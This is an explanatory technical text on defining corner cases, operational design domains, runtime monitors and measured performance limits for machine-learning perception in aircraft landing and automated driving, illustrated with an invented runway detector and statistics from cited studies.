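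| Test pictures | Mixture: AUROC / false alarms | Nearest neighbours: AUROC / false alarms | Mean uncertainty, U3HS: AUROC | Mean uncertainty, P2F: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian streets (IDD) | 99.8 / 0.8% | 99.8 / 0.9% | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| Another driving dataset (A2D2) | 99.9 / 0.6% | 99.9 / 0.9% | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| Fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC) | 99.9 / 0.3% | 99.9 / 0.2% | 29.5 | 44.9 |
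| Cityscapes with added rain | 99.1 / 4.5% | 98.9 / 5.4% | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 84.5 / 64.1% | 85.1 / 62.0% | 50.2 | 66.0 |

Both comparisons with the training set worked almost perfectly on the first three collections. Those pictures also came from other cameras and other places, so the methods may have detected the change of camera as well as the weather. The two collections made from Cityscapes pictures isolate the weather better, and both methods scored lowest there. Mean uncertainty worked poorly. U3HS usually gave lower uncertainty for Indian streets than for the streets it was trained on, which is why its score is far below 50.

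Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the weak result for fog might be harmless, because thin fog hardly affects the networks. As they increased the fog density from 0.005 to 0.01 and 0.02, the mixture method's AUROC rose from 67.8 to 87.2 and 98.5. P2F's accuracy in labelling pixels fell from 75.8 to 73.6 and 68.5, and U3HS's fell from 58.8 to 56.2 and 51.9. The fog was easiest to detect at the density where both networks were least accurate, although three densities are few for a correlation.

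They also simulated sensor failures with image noise and white boxes. Detection improved steadily as the faults grew. But they left out boxes covering less than about 0.7% of the image because the method did not detect them reliably, so the test provides little evidence about single dead pixels.

The last experiment combined both types. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost & Found, a dataset of road scenes with unexpected obstacles, without changing the obstacles or labels. Average precision measures how well a network separates obstacle pixels from the rest, and higher is better. The false-alarm rate for obstacles is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged as obstacles, again when the network catches 95% of the obstacle pixels.

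| Fog density | Fog detection: AUROC | U3HS: average precision / false alarms | P2F: average precision / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.8 / 26.1% | 66.6 / 16.8% |
| 0.005 | 60.5 | 51.7 / 45.4% | 67.6 / 16.0% |
| 0.01 | 70.3 | 49.6 / 43.8% | 68.2 / 15.3% |
| 0.02 | 88.2 | 50.1 / 40.8% | 69.6 / 17.6% |

Fog made U3HS clearly worse at finding obstacles, while P2F stayed about as good as before. Neither network's training data included obstacles in fog, so the distributional definition labels them the same way for both, even though only U3HS had trouble with them. The results also weaken the argument that thin fog is harmless, because U3HS had its highest false-alarm rate in the thinnest fog, which was also the fog that the mixture method detected worst.

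### Is image C a corner case?

Suppose the runway in image C is pale concrete, and the dry fields around it are almost the same colour. The detector gives a probability of only 0.02 that there is a runway.

| Definition | Image C |
|---|---|
| Bolte and colleagues, 2019 | No, because a runway is not a mobile object and its position is easy to predict from earlier frames |
| Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021 | No, because nothing in the scene is unusual |
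| Method layer, 2021 | Yes, because the model overlooks an object |
| Houben and colleagues, 2021 | Yes, because the output is wrong |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2021 | Yes, unless every small disturbance happens to correct the error |
| Heidecker and colleagues, 2024 | No by the formula, but yes if the developers measure the loss against the correct label |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2025 | Only if the training set lacks similar pictures |

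The relevance-weighted loss formula was meant to find important errors, but it can miss a confident one. At 2 km the weight is 5, and by the detector's own estimate the answer "no runway" has an expected loss of 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.4. Using the true probability does not flag the case either, because a person can see the runway and the best possible answer has a loss near 0. Only a test with the correct label reveals the actual loss of 5.

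Under the distributional definition, whether image C is a corner case depends on the training data. If the company trained the detector only on dark asphalt runways, image C is a corner case, and adding pictures of pale runways may solve the problem. If the training set already contains hundreds of pale runways among dry fields, image C is not a corner case, even though the detector misses it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call this an in-distribution error in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. A model can even fail on its own training pictures, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes.

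Guérin and colleagues also show how hard it is to decide what counts as similar. When they brightened an image classifier's test pictures in steps, its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, but no step marked an obvious boundary between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They prefer the concept of a model's scope, the set of inputs on which the model is correct. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applies the same idea to runway detection and distinguishes three problems: inputs outside the ODD, inputs inside the ODD but unlike the training data, and inputs outside the model's scope. With pale runways in the training set, image C has only the third problem.

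### Model versions and requirements

The main objection to error-based definitions is that developers cannot use them to set requirements in advance. As with BSI's January 2020 definition, whether an input counts as a corner case depends on the detector. Guérin and colleagues note that a network with a different architecture or different weights will probably have a different scope. According to Houben and colleagues, some corner cases are specific to the type or layout of the network.

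Suppose the first version of the runway detector misses the runway in 120 of 10,000 test images. The company retrains it, and the second version misses 90. The first version also missed 60 of these but handled the other 30 correctly. A safety case that still listed the old corner cases would include 60 images that the detector now handles and omit 30 that it now misses. A requirement to handle every corner case would be circular, because an input stops being a corner case once the detector handles it.

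The distributional definition is more stable because two networks trained on the same pictures in principle share the same corner cases. But Schmidt and colleagues used one network's features to measure familiarity, and another network might rank the pictures differently. A picture also stops counting as a corner case when the developers add similar pictures to the training set. Schmidt and colleagues regard this as a way of resolving corner cases, but it is not enough for a safety case, because a detector can train on pictures of snowy runways and still fail to detect them.

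### Failures that the parameters do not describe

Defenders of the error-based approach can reply that a stable list is of little use if it omits the inputs on which the network fails. The runway detector's four parameters, for example, do not cover the colour of the runway or the fields. Human judgement does not fill this gap because, as Guérin and colleagues point out, the pictures people find difficult are not necessarily those on which a network performs poorly.

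Errors can also show which parameter the ODD is missing. If 45 of the first version's 120 misses are pale runways among pale fields, the company can measure the contrast in brightness between runway and ground and add it to the ODD as a fifth parameter. Before training the next version, it can then require that the detector miss at most 2 in 100 runways at a low but permitted contrast, a requirement that doesn't depend on which images the first version missed.

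This works only for failures with a pattern that engineers can describe. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) warns that a model can produce a confident output from an image that looks valid, even though its internal features lack the information that the output should depend on. An engineer who looks only at the image may find no cause. If the other 75 misses have nothing visible in common, the company can count them and keep the images for testing later versions, but it cannot use them to set a new limit on visibility, contrast or any other operating condition.

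## How the label changes with the operating domain

The aircraft, the runway detector and the learned model inside the detector can have different limits on visibility or contrast, so the same image can be a corner case for the detector and an ordinary input for the model.

### From the product to the model

Kaakai and colleagues distinguish three levels below the OD of a machine-learning product, each with its own ODD: the subsystem that uses machine learning, the component inside it (which EASA calls the AI/ML constituent), and the model inside the component. A component can contain several models, and designers can adjust the ranges at each level.

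A component's restrictions can also affect the larger system. Cappi and colleagues divided their landing component into three stages. A learned detector draws a box around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and a conventional calculation gives the aircraft's position. The detector alone could hardly tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so Cappi and colleagues limited it to a single candidate runway. Such a limit has to be reported to the system's designers, who can accept it for the whole landing system or change the architecture.

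A model's ODD is often smaller than its component's, usually because data are missing for some conditions. It can also be larger, because training on a broader range of data can make a model perform better and more stably, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

Both possibilities change image A's label for the model, but it remains a corner case for the runway detector. This invented image has a visibility of 5 km and a distance of 5 km, each at the limit of the detector's ODD. If the company has few training images with a visibility below 8 km and restricts the model to 8–50 km, image A is an out-of-domain input for the model, although the detector as a whole still has to handle it. If the company instead trains the model on visibilities of 4–60 km and distances of up to 6 km, image A is an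 ordinary input for the model.

### The take-off envelope

Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off component that operates at Mach 0–0.4 and at altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model inside it has a smaller ODD, covering only 0 feet and above, because there are too few recorded take-offs from airports below sea level to train it on.

| Speed and altitude | For the model | For the component |
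|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4, 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| Mach 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

The third row matters most for a safety case. The component must respond safely to a take-off at −1,300 feet without passing it to the model, so another part of the component has to take over. A report that the model passed all its corner-case tests would cover Mach 0.4 at sea level but not at −1,300 feet. If the safety claim concerns the component, engineers have to test the −1,300-foot point on the complete component, including whatever replaces the model there.

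### Outliers, inliers and novelty

In this scheme, an outlier is any data point outside an ODD, however common it is. Every take-off from an airport below sea level is outside the model's ODD and is therefore an outlier, even if an airline flies from one every morning.

An inlier is a data point that lies inside the ODD only because of a processing error. In the take-off example, an aircraft at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet is far outside the component's ODD, but a scaling mistake turns the altitude into 2,000 feet. A range check will not reveal the mistake, because 2,000 feet is an ordinary altitude for a take-off. Engineers would need an independent source of altitude to notice it.

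Novelty data satisfy every range in the ODD but would have been outside it if the designers had listed another parameter. Kaakai and colleagues use air temperature as the missing parameter. The Mach number M is the aircraft's true airspeed v divided by the local speed of sound a, which rises with the square root of the absolute temperature T:

M = v / a, where a ∝ √T

At the same airspeed, an aircraft has a lower Mach number in warmer air. A model trained in a cooler climate receives the lower number and responds as if the aircraft were flying more slowly. In the example, the model responds to a point at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet in the way that suits Mach 0.225 at the same altitude.

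Those figures exaggerate the effect. Temperature alone would lower Mach 0.3 to 0.225 only if the air at 14,000 feet were about 190 °C. Air 20 °C warmer than standard would lower it to about 0.289. But the smaller error is just as hard to notice, because speed and altitude are both well inside their ranges and the combination is common.

Kaakai and colleagues conclude that monitors may be unable to detect novelty data in operation. They reason that if the designers had known how to detect the condition behind such data, they would have made it a parameter of the ODD, and the data would no longer be novelty. This argument is a little too strong, because designers may be able to detect a condition without knowing that it matters. Airliners, for example, already measure the outside temperature. A monitor that examines the input itself may also react to a condition that nobody listed.

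*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tested two monitors in an aircraft landing experiment. The first compared the aircraft's position and angles with the six ranges of the approach cone. The second measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values compared with the training set. The researchers then added fog, blur, noise or brightness to the test images without changing the recorded position and angles, so the first monitor could not detect the change. In the thickest fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of images. The image monitor reduced the undetected errors to 1.2%, but only by rejecting about 95% of all images. With a medium amount of frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and 32.7% were still undetected errors after monitoring.

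For the runway detector, a snow-covered runway with a water film of 0 mm is novelty if the company would have excluded snow had it thought of it. The label is less clear for image C, which shows a pale runway among pale fields. Suppose the company adds contrast to the ODD as a fifth parameter. If it sets the lower limit above the contrast in image C, the image was novelty all along. If it sets the limit below that contrast, the image is nominal and the detector has to find the runway. The label then depends on a requirement that the company wrote after the failure.

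A parameter missing from the ODD can also make a data point look like an outlier when it should have been nominal. An image taken in 4 km visibility is outside the runway detector's ODD, but the company might have accepted it if the ODD had included whether the runway lights were on.

### The specified ODD and the one met in service

Heavier aircraft, such as cargo aircraft, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. According to Kaakai and colleagues, if the component encounters such a take-off in service, either its designers never intended it for cargo aircraft or they missed a requirement. In the second case, the component's ODD as operated extends to Mach 0.5, while its ODD as specified still ends at 0.4.

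This changes the labels even though the aircraft and the model stay the same. Mach 0.45 at 5,000 feet is an outlier under the specified ODD but nominal under the operated one. Mach 0.4 at 5,000 feet goes from edge case to nominal, and Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet goes from corner case to edge case. If the company rewrites the limit as Mach 0.5, its documents will match its operations again, but it still won't have evidence about how the model behaves at Mach 0.45. The company needs either new training and test data or a rule that keeps the component off cargo aircraft.

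The road-vehicle standard ISO 34503 distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is what a system may meet in the real world. As Cappi and colleagues explain, nobody can fully specify the target operational domain. Designers have to bring the ODD as close to it as they can and make sure the system switches off outside the ODD.

Training data can also fall outside the specification. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images in the original runway dataset, about 64%, were inside the approach cone, and removed the rest before training. A company that skipped this check would have unintentionally trained its model on a wider region than the one in its safety case.

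### The objection to ODDs in human terms

Ryan and McDermid's 2024 position paper from the University of York, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argues that these ODDs describe the wrong thing. An engineer can build a pump for a stated temperature range and add a sensor that shows when the temperature leaves it. A human operator also understands the operating conditions much as the designers do. A neural network, however, receives arrays of numbers, and the conditions under which it works may not match any that people would list. In one of the paper's examples, a widely used object detector labels street art on a building as a bus.

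Ryan and McDermid expect little from describing the ODD in more detail, testing more edge cases or collecting more data. These measures may close a few gaps at a high cost, and may also create false confidence. They would still use a human description to design the model. After training, they would investigate where the model actually works, and look for ways to make the whole system safe where the model does not. They would retrain it only if a gap was serious and they had no better remedy.

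The landing experiment supports their diagnosis. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 unaltered test images, and the monitor that checked position and angles rejected 20.5% of them. The published rates imply that the detector was wrong on about 22% of the rejected images and 20% of the accepted ones. The approach cone therefore hardly separated the images the detector could handle from the rest, even though the researchers had trained the detector only on images from inside the cone. The test was narrow because the synthetic images all show clear daylight and the monitor checked only geometry. The researchers also used a strict standard that required a predicted box to overlap the true one by at least 70%.

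A third monitor compared the model's internal features with those recorded during correct detections. It rejected fewer images, 10.6%, but the detector was wrong on about 38% of them. Signals from inside the model therefore predicted its errors better than the aircraft's position did, as Ryan and McDermid would expect. But this monitor did badly on altered images, catching little more than a quarter of the errors in the thickest fog and fewer than 6% with the strongest noise. All three monitors together reduced undetected errors on the unaltered images from 20.2% to 10.5% of the test set, while rejecting another 31.1% that the detector had handled correctly.

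Ryan and McDermid do not know whether their proposal is feasible. Engineers would have to translate what they find inside a network into real-world conditions, and retraining could change the result. A safety case also needs limits that people can follow. A pilot can obey a minimum visibility of 5 km, but not a limit on the network's internal features.

### How engineers write ODDs now

Some current methods already combine a human description with a check of the model. Cappi and colleagues sort the contents of a landing image by how much they should matter:

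- The runway's shape and main markings are essential.
- The control tower and taxiways can support a detection, but the model must work without them.
- The colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference.
- Traffic signs or a central divider suggest that the supposed runway is a motorway.

They propose comparing this list with what a trained model relies on, using explanation methods, which estimate which parts of an image influenced an output. If vegetation colour influences a detection, the comparison would reveal a bias to remove. They had not yet carried out the comparison, and because it would start from correct detections and false alarms, it could overlook why the model missed a runway like the one in image C.

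EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, accepts part of the York criticism. It warns that judging image data only by parameters such as altitude, time of day or brightness "might be too shallow", and that nobody can codify every possible background. It therefore suggests additional techniques that work on the images themselves. But developers still have to check whether their data are complete by comparing them with the ODD, so they can overlook a condition that the ODD omits.

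Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) offer the most detailed procedure for writing the ODD. Their OD is a table in which each row gives an attribute, its range and unit, and whether the system may operate there. For the component, they add columns for the distribution of the values and the sensor that supplies them. They then convert the attributes into quantities that the component can perceive. Their test case is a collision-avoidance system for altitudes of 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network that recommends climbs and descents needs only the difference in altitude between two aircraft. If each aircraft moves vertically toward the other at 5,000 feet per minute, they close 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, so the range for this difference becomes −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

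The procedure finds parameters that others missed. Werner and colleagues count 16 attributes in their ODD for horizontal manoeuvres, compared with six in an earlier ODD for the same task. The earlier one omitted the type of aircraft, so its developers could have included helicopters in the training data without breaking any rule.

The tables also have weaknesses. Werner and colleagues assume that an attribute missing from the table does not affect the system, and they leave developers to validate this. Novelty data arise when that assumption is wrong. The format also cannot express a condition that involves two parameters, so the take-off component's ODD would become a full rectangle, and Mach 0 at 15,000 feet would change from an infeasible corner case to a feasible one. In the finished example, the distribution column is empty except where a value is constant. One of those constants is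 the pilot's reaction time, which is set to 0 seconds. Taken literally, this puts every encounter with a human pilot outside the specified ODD.

The York objection is weaker for collision avoidance than for cameras, because the network's inputs, such as height differences and speeds, are much the same quantities that people use to describe an encounter. Werner and colleagues admit that developers do not know which patterns matter most for models that extract their own features from images.

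The method from Christensen and colleagues at DLR, which derives the ODD from recorded operation, can represent combinations that the table cannot. In one test they cut a region out of the collision-avoidance data. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents around the remaining points, wrongly included 55% of the test points from that region, while their method included 4%. But their method also rejected many permitted conditions, because the recorded encounters did not reach large parts of the known ODDs. At the calibrated threshold, it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the known ODD for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones. The people who build such an ODD must also still choose its parameters. Christensen and colleagues warn that the result shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. The ODD therefore includes dangerous conditions that are common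 in the recordings and treats harmless ones that nobody recorded as outliers.

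## How performance limits are found, measured and stated

An ODD lists the conditions in which a system should work, but not how well it works in each of them. Developers must measure this before they can declare a performance limit. For road vehicles, the usual vocabulary comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as SOTIF. ISO lists the standard as due for revision. It covers driver assistance and automated driving, not landing cameras, but its terms fit the runway detector well enough.

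### Failures without a fault

A camera can be in perfect working order and still lose a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 26262 deals with faults such as broken hardware and software bugs, so it does not cover this case. ISO (2022) calls the weakness behind such a failure a functional insufficiency, which can take two forms:

- An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers specified. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the system cannot process it properly.
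- A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the limited range of a sensor.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) uses an object detector to illustrate insufficiency of specification and performance insufficiency. The specification is insufficient if the developers chose a detection range that is too short for the ODD, and the performance is insufficient if the detector misses too many obstacles within its range. For the runway detector, the missing contrast parameter is an insufficiency of specification, and losing the runway against the sun is a performance insufficiency.

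A triggering condition is a circumstance in the surroundings that activates a performance insufficiency. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, and the performance insufficiency is the system's low accuracy.

Several things must go wrong before a perception error hurts anyone. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) describe how glare can lead to a collision. The camera fails to detect the vehicle ahead, the software that tracks objects or combines sensor data does not compensate, and the car brakes too late. A collision then happens only if another vehicle is close. If the glare lasts for only one frame, the tracking software will very likely make up for the missed detection.

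Czarnecki and Kuwajima define hazardous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected as the car approaches it. A car can compensate for a brief lapse by braking harder afterwards, but not for a long one. Counting missed frames without regard to their order does not distinguish 30 scattered misses from 30 consecutive ones.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the ISO standard uses "hazardous behaviour" throughout without defining it. Readers cannot infer the meaning from related terms, because ISO defines triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies by the hazardous behaviour they contribute to. Putze and colleagues propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as any behaviour that can lead to a hazard. A company must still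 turn this into a number, such as how long the runway can be missing from the runway detector's output before the crew are in danger.

### How a limit becomes known and hazardous

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas by number. The examples in this table are invented.

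| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: glare hides the runway in one image, and the detector finds it again in the next | Area 2: glare hides the runway for several seconds, and the company has seen this in tests |
| Unknown | Area 4: a new kind of approach lighting that nobody has tested but that the detector handles | Area 3: a pale runway among pale fields, before anyone has noticed the misses |

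Long losses of the runway in glare belong to Area 3 before anyone suspects that a low sun is a problem. Once an engineer suspects it, ISO calls the low sun a "potential" triggering condition. If tests confirm that it leads to hazardous behaviour, the engineer can drop the word "potential", and the scenarios move to Area 2. Only the developers' knowledge has changed, while the camera and the model are the same. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle".

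An anticipated performance limit does not always place a scenario in Area 2. If the detector detects the runway less often in light haze but never loses it for long, the scenario belongs to Area 1 even though the limit is real. The classification can also depend on the ODD. Zhang and colleagues consider the boundary between a functional insufficiency and leaving the ODD potentially vague, because they know of no method that defines an ODD completely.

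Developers also need a criterion for acceptable risk. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), under ISO 21448 they set this criterion after identifying the hazards and use it to judge the triggering conditions. If a known condition fails the criterion, they change the system and repeat the analysis. The hazard analysis explicitly extends beyond the operational design domain (ODD).

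The standard contains no general figure for an acceptable number of hazardous scenarios. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk instead. One worked example in the standard, which Betschinske and colleagues analyse, concerns emergency braking without a reason. If all vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

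B = M / A

and the system may brake without reason at most once in B kilometres. This is a strict comparison, since many unnecessary braking events do not cause a collision. On the other hand, Betschinske and colleagues point out that it ignores the rear-end collisions that the system fails to prevent.

### Listing candidate conditions

One way to find candidates is to start from the known weaknesses of the technology. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, did this for camera perception in highly automated cars. They took five limitations of neural networks from an earlier classification:

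- poor generalization to data unlike the training data
- high demand for computing power
- decisions that people cannot explain
- implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in the air
- sensitivity to small changes in the input, including deliberate attacks

Each limitation went through a safety analysis and a security analysis. The safety analysis, from ISO 26262, rates a hazard by the severity of possible injuries, exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to prevent harm. For example, a driver was judged to have some chance of regaining control after an implausible output but no time to react to a delayed one. The security analysis, from the vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, rates the impact of an attack and how feasible it is.

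In their security analysis, Pavlitska and colleagues rated poor generalization and sensitivity to small changes as high risk in every threat scenario. They rated the other three limitations as medium risk, apart from one low rating for delayed outputs. They say these ratings reflect their own judgement rather than incident data. They also write that ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep neural networks. The standard may not use that exact term, but its introduction names machine learning, and its scope includes functional insufficiencies of "artificial intelligence-based algorithms".

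A list like this helps a team avoid overlooking a type of weakness, but "poor generalization" is too broad to test directly. The team has to work out which surroundings expose it, such as snow, pale concrete or a low sun. ISO 21448 starts with the surroundings and lists factors in the scene, though it does not present the list as complete.

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extend a list of triggering conditions with recorded data. The case study, at Bosch, used lidar and about 20,000 recorded instances, mostly from European motorways.

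1. Experts name the conditions that they expect to cause missed objects, such as reflections or objects that partly hide one another.
2. The researchers enter these conditions in a Bayesian network, a model of which conditions influence which outcomes. From the training data, they calculate how often a miss follows each combination.
3. They look for scenes in the test data with too many outcomes that the model rates as unlikely.
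4. Experts inspect those scenes. They either put the result down to chance or name a new condition, such as dense traffic.
5. The researchers add the new condition to the model and repeat the test. If the surprising scenes become less of a problem, the experts may accept the condition.

Chance strongly affects which scenes the third step picks out. At a significance level of 5%, for example, the method picks out a scene if more than 5% of its outcomes are among the 5% least likely. A scene with ten independent outcomes would be picked out by chance about 40% of the time, so the experts' inspection is essential.

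The method would suit image C, the pale runway, because a model based only on the detector's four parameters would give that miss a very low probability. But the company would have to label the contrast between runway and ground in all its recordings before it could test that condition.

### Measuring the low-sun limit

Suppose the company records 6,400 approaches with the runway detector running in the background. The figures in this example are invented. Each approach is one trial, whereas the earlier low-sun figures counted single images. An approach counts as a miss if the detector fails to find the runway for at least three seconds in a row.

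| Sun angle from the camera axis | Approaches | Misses | Miss rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 degrees | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 5.3–10.5% |
| More than 10 degrees | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% | 0.11–0.35% |

The overall miss rate is 42 in 6,400, or 0.66%. If the company allows at most 2 misses in 100 approaches, the detector passes on average but fails clearly in low sun.

The interval is necessary because 400 approaches are only a sample, and another 400 might have produced 25 or 36 misses. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If p is the share of misses in n approaches, its two ends are

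[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the low sun, p = 0.075 and n = 400, which gives

(0.0798 ± 0.0263) / 1.0096 = 0.053 to 0.105

If the company repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true miss rate. A simpler formula, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when misses are rare. For 0 misses in 50 approaches, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the detector can never fail. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 7.1%.

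Both formulas assume independent trials, which is why the company counts approaches instead of images. Even approaches can resemble one another, for example if 20 took place at the same airport on the same evening. If the 400 approaches contained only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval for the low-sun miss rate would widen to 3.8–14.4%, which is still entirely above 2%.

The company also has to justify the boundary at 10 degrees. It can do so by dividing the same approaches into narrower bands.

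| Sun angle | Approaches | Misses | Miss rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 degrees | 150 | 19 | 12.7% | 8.3–18.9% |
| 5–10 degrees | 250 | 11 | 4.4% | 2.5–7.7% |
| 10–20 degrees | 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 0.2–1.7% |
| Over 20 degrees | 5,500 | 9 | 0.16% | 0.09–0.31% |

If the permitted miss rate is 2%, the intervals for the first two bands lie entirely above it and those for the last two entirely below it. Ten degrees is therefore a reasonable boundary. But an engineer who tries many boundaries and keeps the one that looks best will tend to exaggerate the difference between the two sides. Approaches flown after the company has fixed the boundary would test it more fairly.

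### What an average can hide

*CUBICS* contains a real example of measurement by condition. The researchers trained an object detector, YOLOv12, on a large collection of street scenes called BDD100K and tested it on 10,000 further images with labels for weather and time of day. They report these results for people in the images:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
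| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The overall figure is close to the result for clear days, so it does not show the problem in fog. To account for the small number of foggy observations, *CUBICS* adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation. The estimated detection rate in fog becomes 6 in 24, or 25%, with an uncertainty of 2/24, or 8.3%, compared with an uncertainty of 0.05% for clear days. When the only observation is a truck on a foggy night that the detector missed, the estimate is 33% with an uncertainty of 67%, whereas a plain calculation would give a detection rate of 0%.

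The starting assumption affects the estimate when there are few observations. When the researchers changed it from pessimistic to optimistic, the estimate for people in fog rose from 22% to 28%, while the estimate for clear days stayed at 65%. They also tested the method in a simulation of eight situations with known failure rates. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, but less certain for the rarer situations.

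*CUBICS* lists fog at dawn or dusk among the situations in which performance looks adequate but needs more tests. That is a strange classification, because the system found only 5 of 22 people in those conditions. The Wilson interval for the share found is about 10–43%, well below the 65% for clear days, so there is already good reason to suspect a performance limit. The main doubt is whether the 22 people count as separate trials. *CUBICS* treats every person as independent, but several may have stood in the same foggy street.

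Dividing the ODD more finely also quickly reduces the data available for each situation. If the company split each of the runway detector's four parameters into five bands, it would have 5⁴ = 625 situations and, on average, about ten approaches for each. *CUBICS* acknowledges this problem and suggests grouping situations in a hierarchy. Its overall estimate also omits any condition that the division doesn't include.

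### Writing the limit as a condition with a number

The company could state its low-sun limit like this:

*With the sun within 10 degrees of the camera axis, the runway detector loses the runway for three seconds or longer in 7.5% of approaches (30 of 400; 95% interval 5.3–10.5%). At larger angles it does so in 0.2% (12 of 6,000; 0.11–0.35%).*

The statement should also name the camera, the model version, and the airports and seasons of the trial. A cautious reader will plan with 10.5%. The sun angle is a good condition to state because a flight computer can calculate it from the time and the aircraft's position and direction. "Strong glare" might describe the cause better, but two pilots could disagree about whether it was present.

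A single threshold can be too crude if its effect depends on the situation. *When and How Severely* (2026) measures how sensor noise affects driving models that turn camera images and language into a planned path. A common noise limit for six driving scenarios was stricter than necessary for four of them. The paper therefore proposes a separate threshold for each scenario, with a 95% interval, and a second limit on the share of severe deviations. Two disturbances can have the same average effect on the path even if one causes mostly small errors and the other causes many dangerous ones. Similarly, losing the runway at 4 km gives the crew more time to react than losing it at 600 m, although both count as one miss in the company's statement.

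Another approach is to state how wrong the output can be. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use perception contracts for this purpose. For each true state of the vehicle, a contract gives the set of outputs that the perception system may produce within a stated set of weather and lighting conditions. For a car that is really 20 m ahead, the set might contain every estimate from 17 to 24 m (an invented range). A contract M must meet two requirements:

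- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x). The actual output h, for a true state x in conditions e, always lies in the permitted set.
- Correctness: f(x, g(M(x))) ⊆ R. Whichever permitted output the controller g receives, the vehicle's motion f keeps it inside a set R of safe states.

If both hold, perception errors cannot make the vehicle unsafe under those conditions. A contract is hard to use on the road because the vehicle has only an estimate of the true state. Miao and colleagues therefore reversed the contract. A neural network infers a set of true states that could have produced each estimate, and the controller acts as if the most dangerous of them were real.

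The test used a driving simulator with three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With learned perception, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear skies and unsafe in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe and increased the time needed to complete the corrected scenarios by an average of 2.8%.

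Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to violations of conformance. They had learned the contract from about 5,000 recorded pairs of true states and estimates, and on new data the inferred set included the true state 91.2% of the time, whereas the proof of safety requires 100%. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same controller, and none with another that faced the same weather and roads. The choice of controller probably affected which positions the car got into, and therefore which perception errors occurred. Even a carefully measured error bound for a perception system may thus depend on the vehicle and controller used in the trial.

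### Images that carry both labels

Image B, with the sun at 8 degrees and 1 mm of water on the runway, is a corner case under the definitions based on rarity, and it also lies within the declared low-sun limit. Both labels can apply because "corner case" in this sense describes how unusual the input is, and "anticipated performance limit" refers to what the developers knew about the failure before release.

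| | Failure known before release | Failure unknown before release |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | Low sun at the airport with westward evening landings: a performance limit | Image C, a pale runway in ordinary weather: an undiscovered weakness, and a corner case only under some definitions based on errors or training data |
| Unusual input | Image B: a performance limit and a corner case | The sun at 15 degrees, reflected into the lens by a very wet runway, which nobody has tested: a corner case |

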